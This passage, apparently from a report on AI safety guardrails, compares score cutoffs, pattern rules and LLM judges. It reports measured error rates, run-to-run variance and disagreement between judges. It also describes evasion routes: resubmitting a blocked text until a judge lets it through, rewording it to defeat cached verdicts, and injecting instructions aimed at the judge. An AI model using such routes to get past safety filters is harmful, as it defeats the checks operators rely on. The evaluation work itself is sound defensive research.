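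The researchers also criticise GPT-5.6-sol because 31% of the verdicts it changed when the policy was reworded, with its meaning kept the same, were on clear cases. But random variation between runs is enough to explain these changes, since rewording did not make this judge change its verdicts more often.

Because a judge's verdict on the same text can vary randomly, attackers can get a blocked text through by resubmitting it. If a judge blocks a certain text 70% of the time, someone who submits it five times has an 83% chance of getting it through at least once. Storing the first verdict for each text would prevent this, but the attacker could get a new verdict by changing one word.

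Overall scores can hide this variation. Sreedhar and colleagues had one of their reasoning models judge each text in a training set four times, and it was wrong at least once on 15% of the texts. Yet in their main tests, F1 on the safety benchmarks typically varied by less than half a percentage point between runs, because new errors in one run replaced errors from another.

Results also vary with the judge's instructions. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a small Llama model sorted about 2.46 million outputs by type of behaviour, such as refusing or complying. It did this three times, each with a different version of the judging prompt, and gave 75.1% of the outputs the same label every time. The effect on a guardrail could be smaller, because a different label doesn't always change whether a response is blocked.

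Two judges often give different verdicts on the same record. In Weng and colleagues' test, agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 63% to 88%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found conflicting verdicts among six judges on about 350 safety prompts, and the amount of disagreement depended on the safety criterion. An operator who switches judges therefore has to measure the error rates again, even if the policy stays the same.

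Sometimes software can't read a judge model's answer. Gemini 3 Flash produced badly formatted answers for 55 of 300 records. Mozilla.ai's software blocks the text when this happens, which is safe but can add many false alarms.

The text under review can also contain instructions aimed at the judge. One test ran OpenAI's judge models as ordinary chatbots, with user messages that tried to make them say "access granted" against their instructions. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. OpenAI doesn't intend these models for chat, and the test doesn't measure how often an attacker could change a verdict. The results are still a reason to include such attacks when testing a judge.

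### Cutoffs, written rules and judges compared

The table compares the three methods and gives evidence from the tests described so far. Many real guardrails combine these methods, and each part can fail in its own way.

| Question | Method | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the line? | Cutoff | Whoever picks the number, sometimes a software supplier | Mozilla.ai took its default of 0.5 for HarmAug-Guard from a paper |
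| | Written rule | Whoever writes the patterns or limits | Red Hat's example used a list of 35 patterns |
| | Judge | The author of the policy, together with the developer of the model | Judges with the same policy agreed on 63% to 88% of records (Weng and colleagues) |
| How can an operator change it? | Cutoff | Move the number and count the new errors on stored scores | A new cutoff cut MTK's false positives on real prompts from 23.6% to 5.4% (Tehabsim and colleagues) |
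| | Written rule | Edit a pattern and search old texts for the effect | Requiring "your filter" would let Red Hat's webcam question through |
| | Judge | Rewrite the policy and run the judge again | A lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts (Weng and colleagues) |
| What error rate can an operator promise? | Cutoff | A false positive rate for harmless texts like those in the sample, but no detection rate for new attacks | Cutoffs set for 1% on WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another collection; miss rates at Biswas's fixed cutoffs ranged from 1% to 97% |
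| | Written rule | Almost no false matches for known files, but no general rate for rules about meaning | One pattern list flagged 0% of one harmless set and 22.9% of another (Shire and Kim) |
| | Judge | Only a measured rate for one model, one policy and similar texts | gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 10.0% of harmless prompts in XSTest and 43.9% in OR-Bench (Mozilla.ai) |
| How does it fail? | Cutoff | The scores change while the number stays the same | After one model update, false positives rose from 1.01% to 15.12% (Shire and Kim) |
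| | Written rule | It misses other wordings and blocks harmless matches | Patterns judged both documents correctly in 17.5% of Rai's pairs |
| | Judge | Its verdict varies between runs or with the wording of the policy | Identical runs disagreed in 0.7% to 6.8% of comparisons (Weng and colleagues) |
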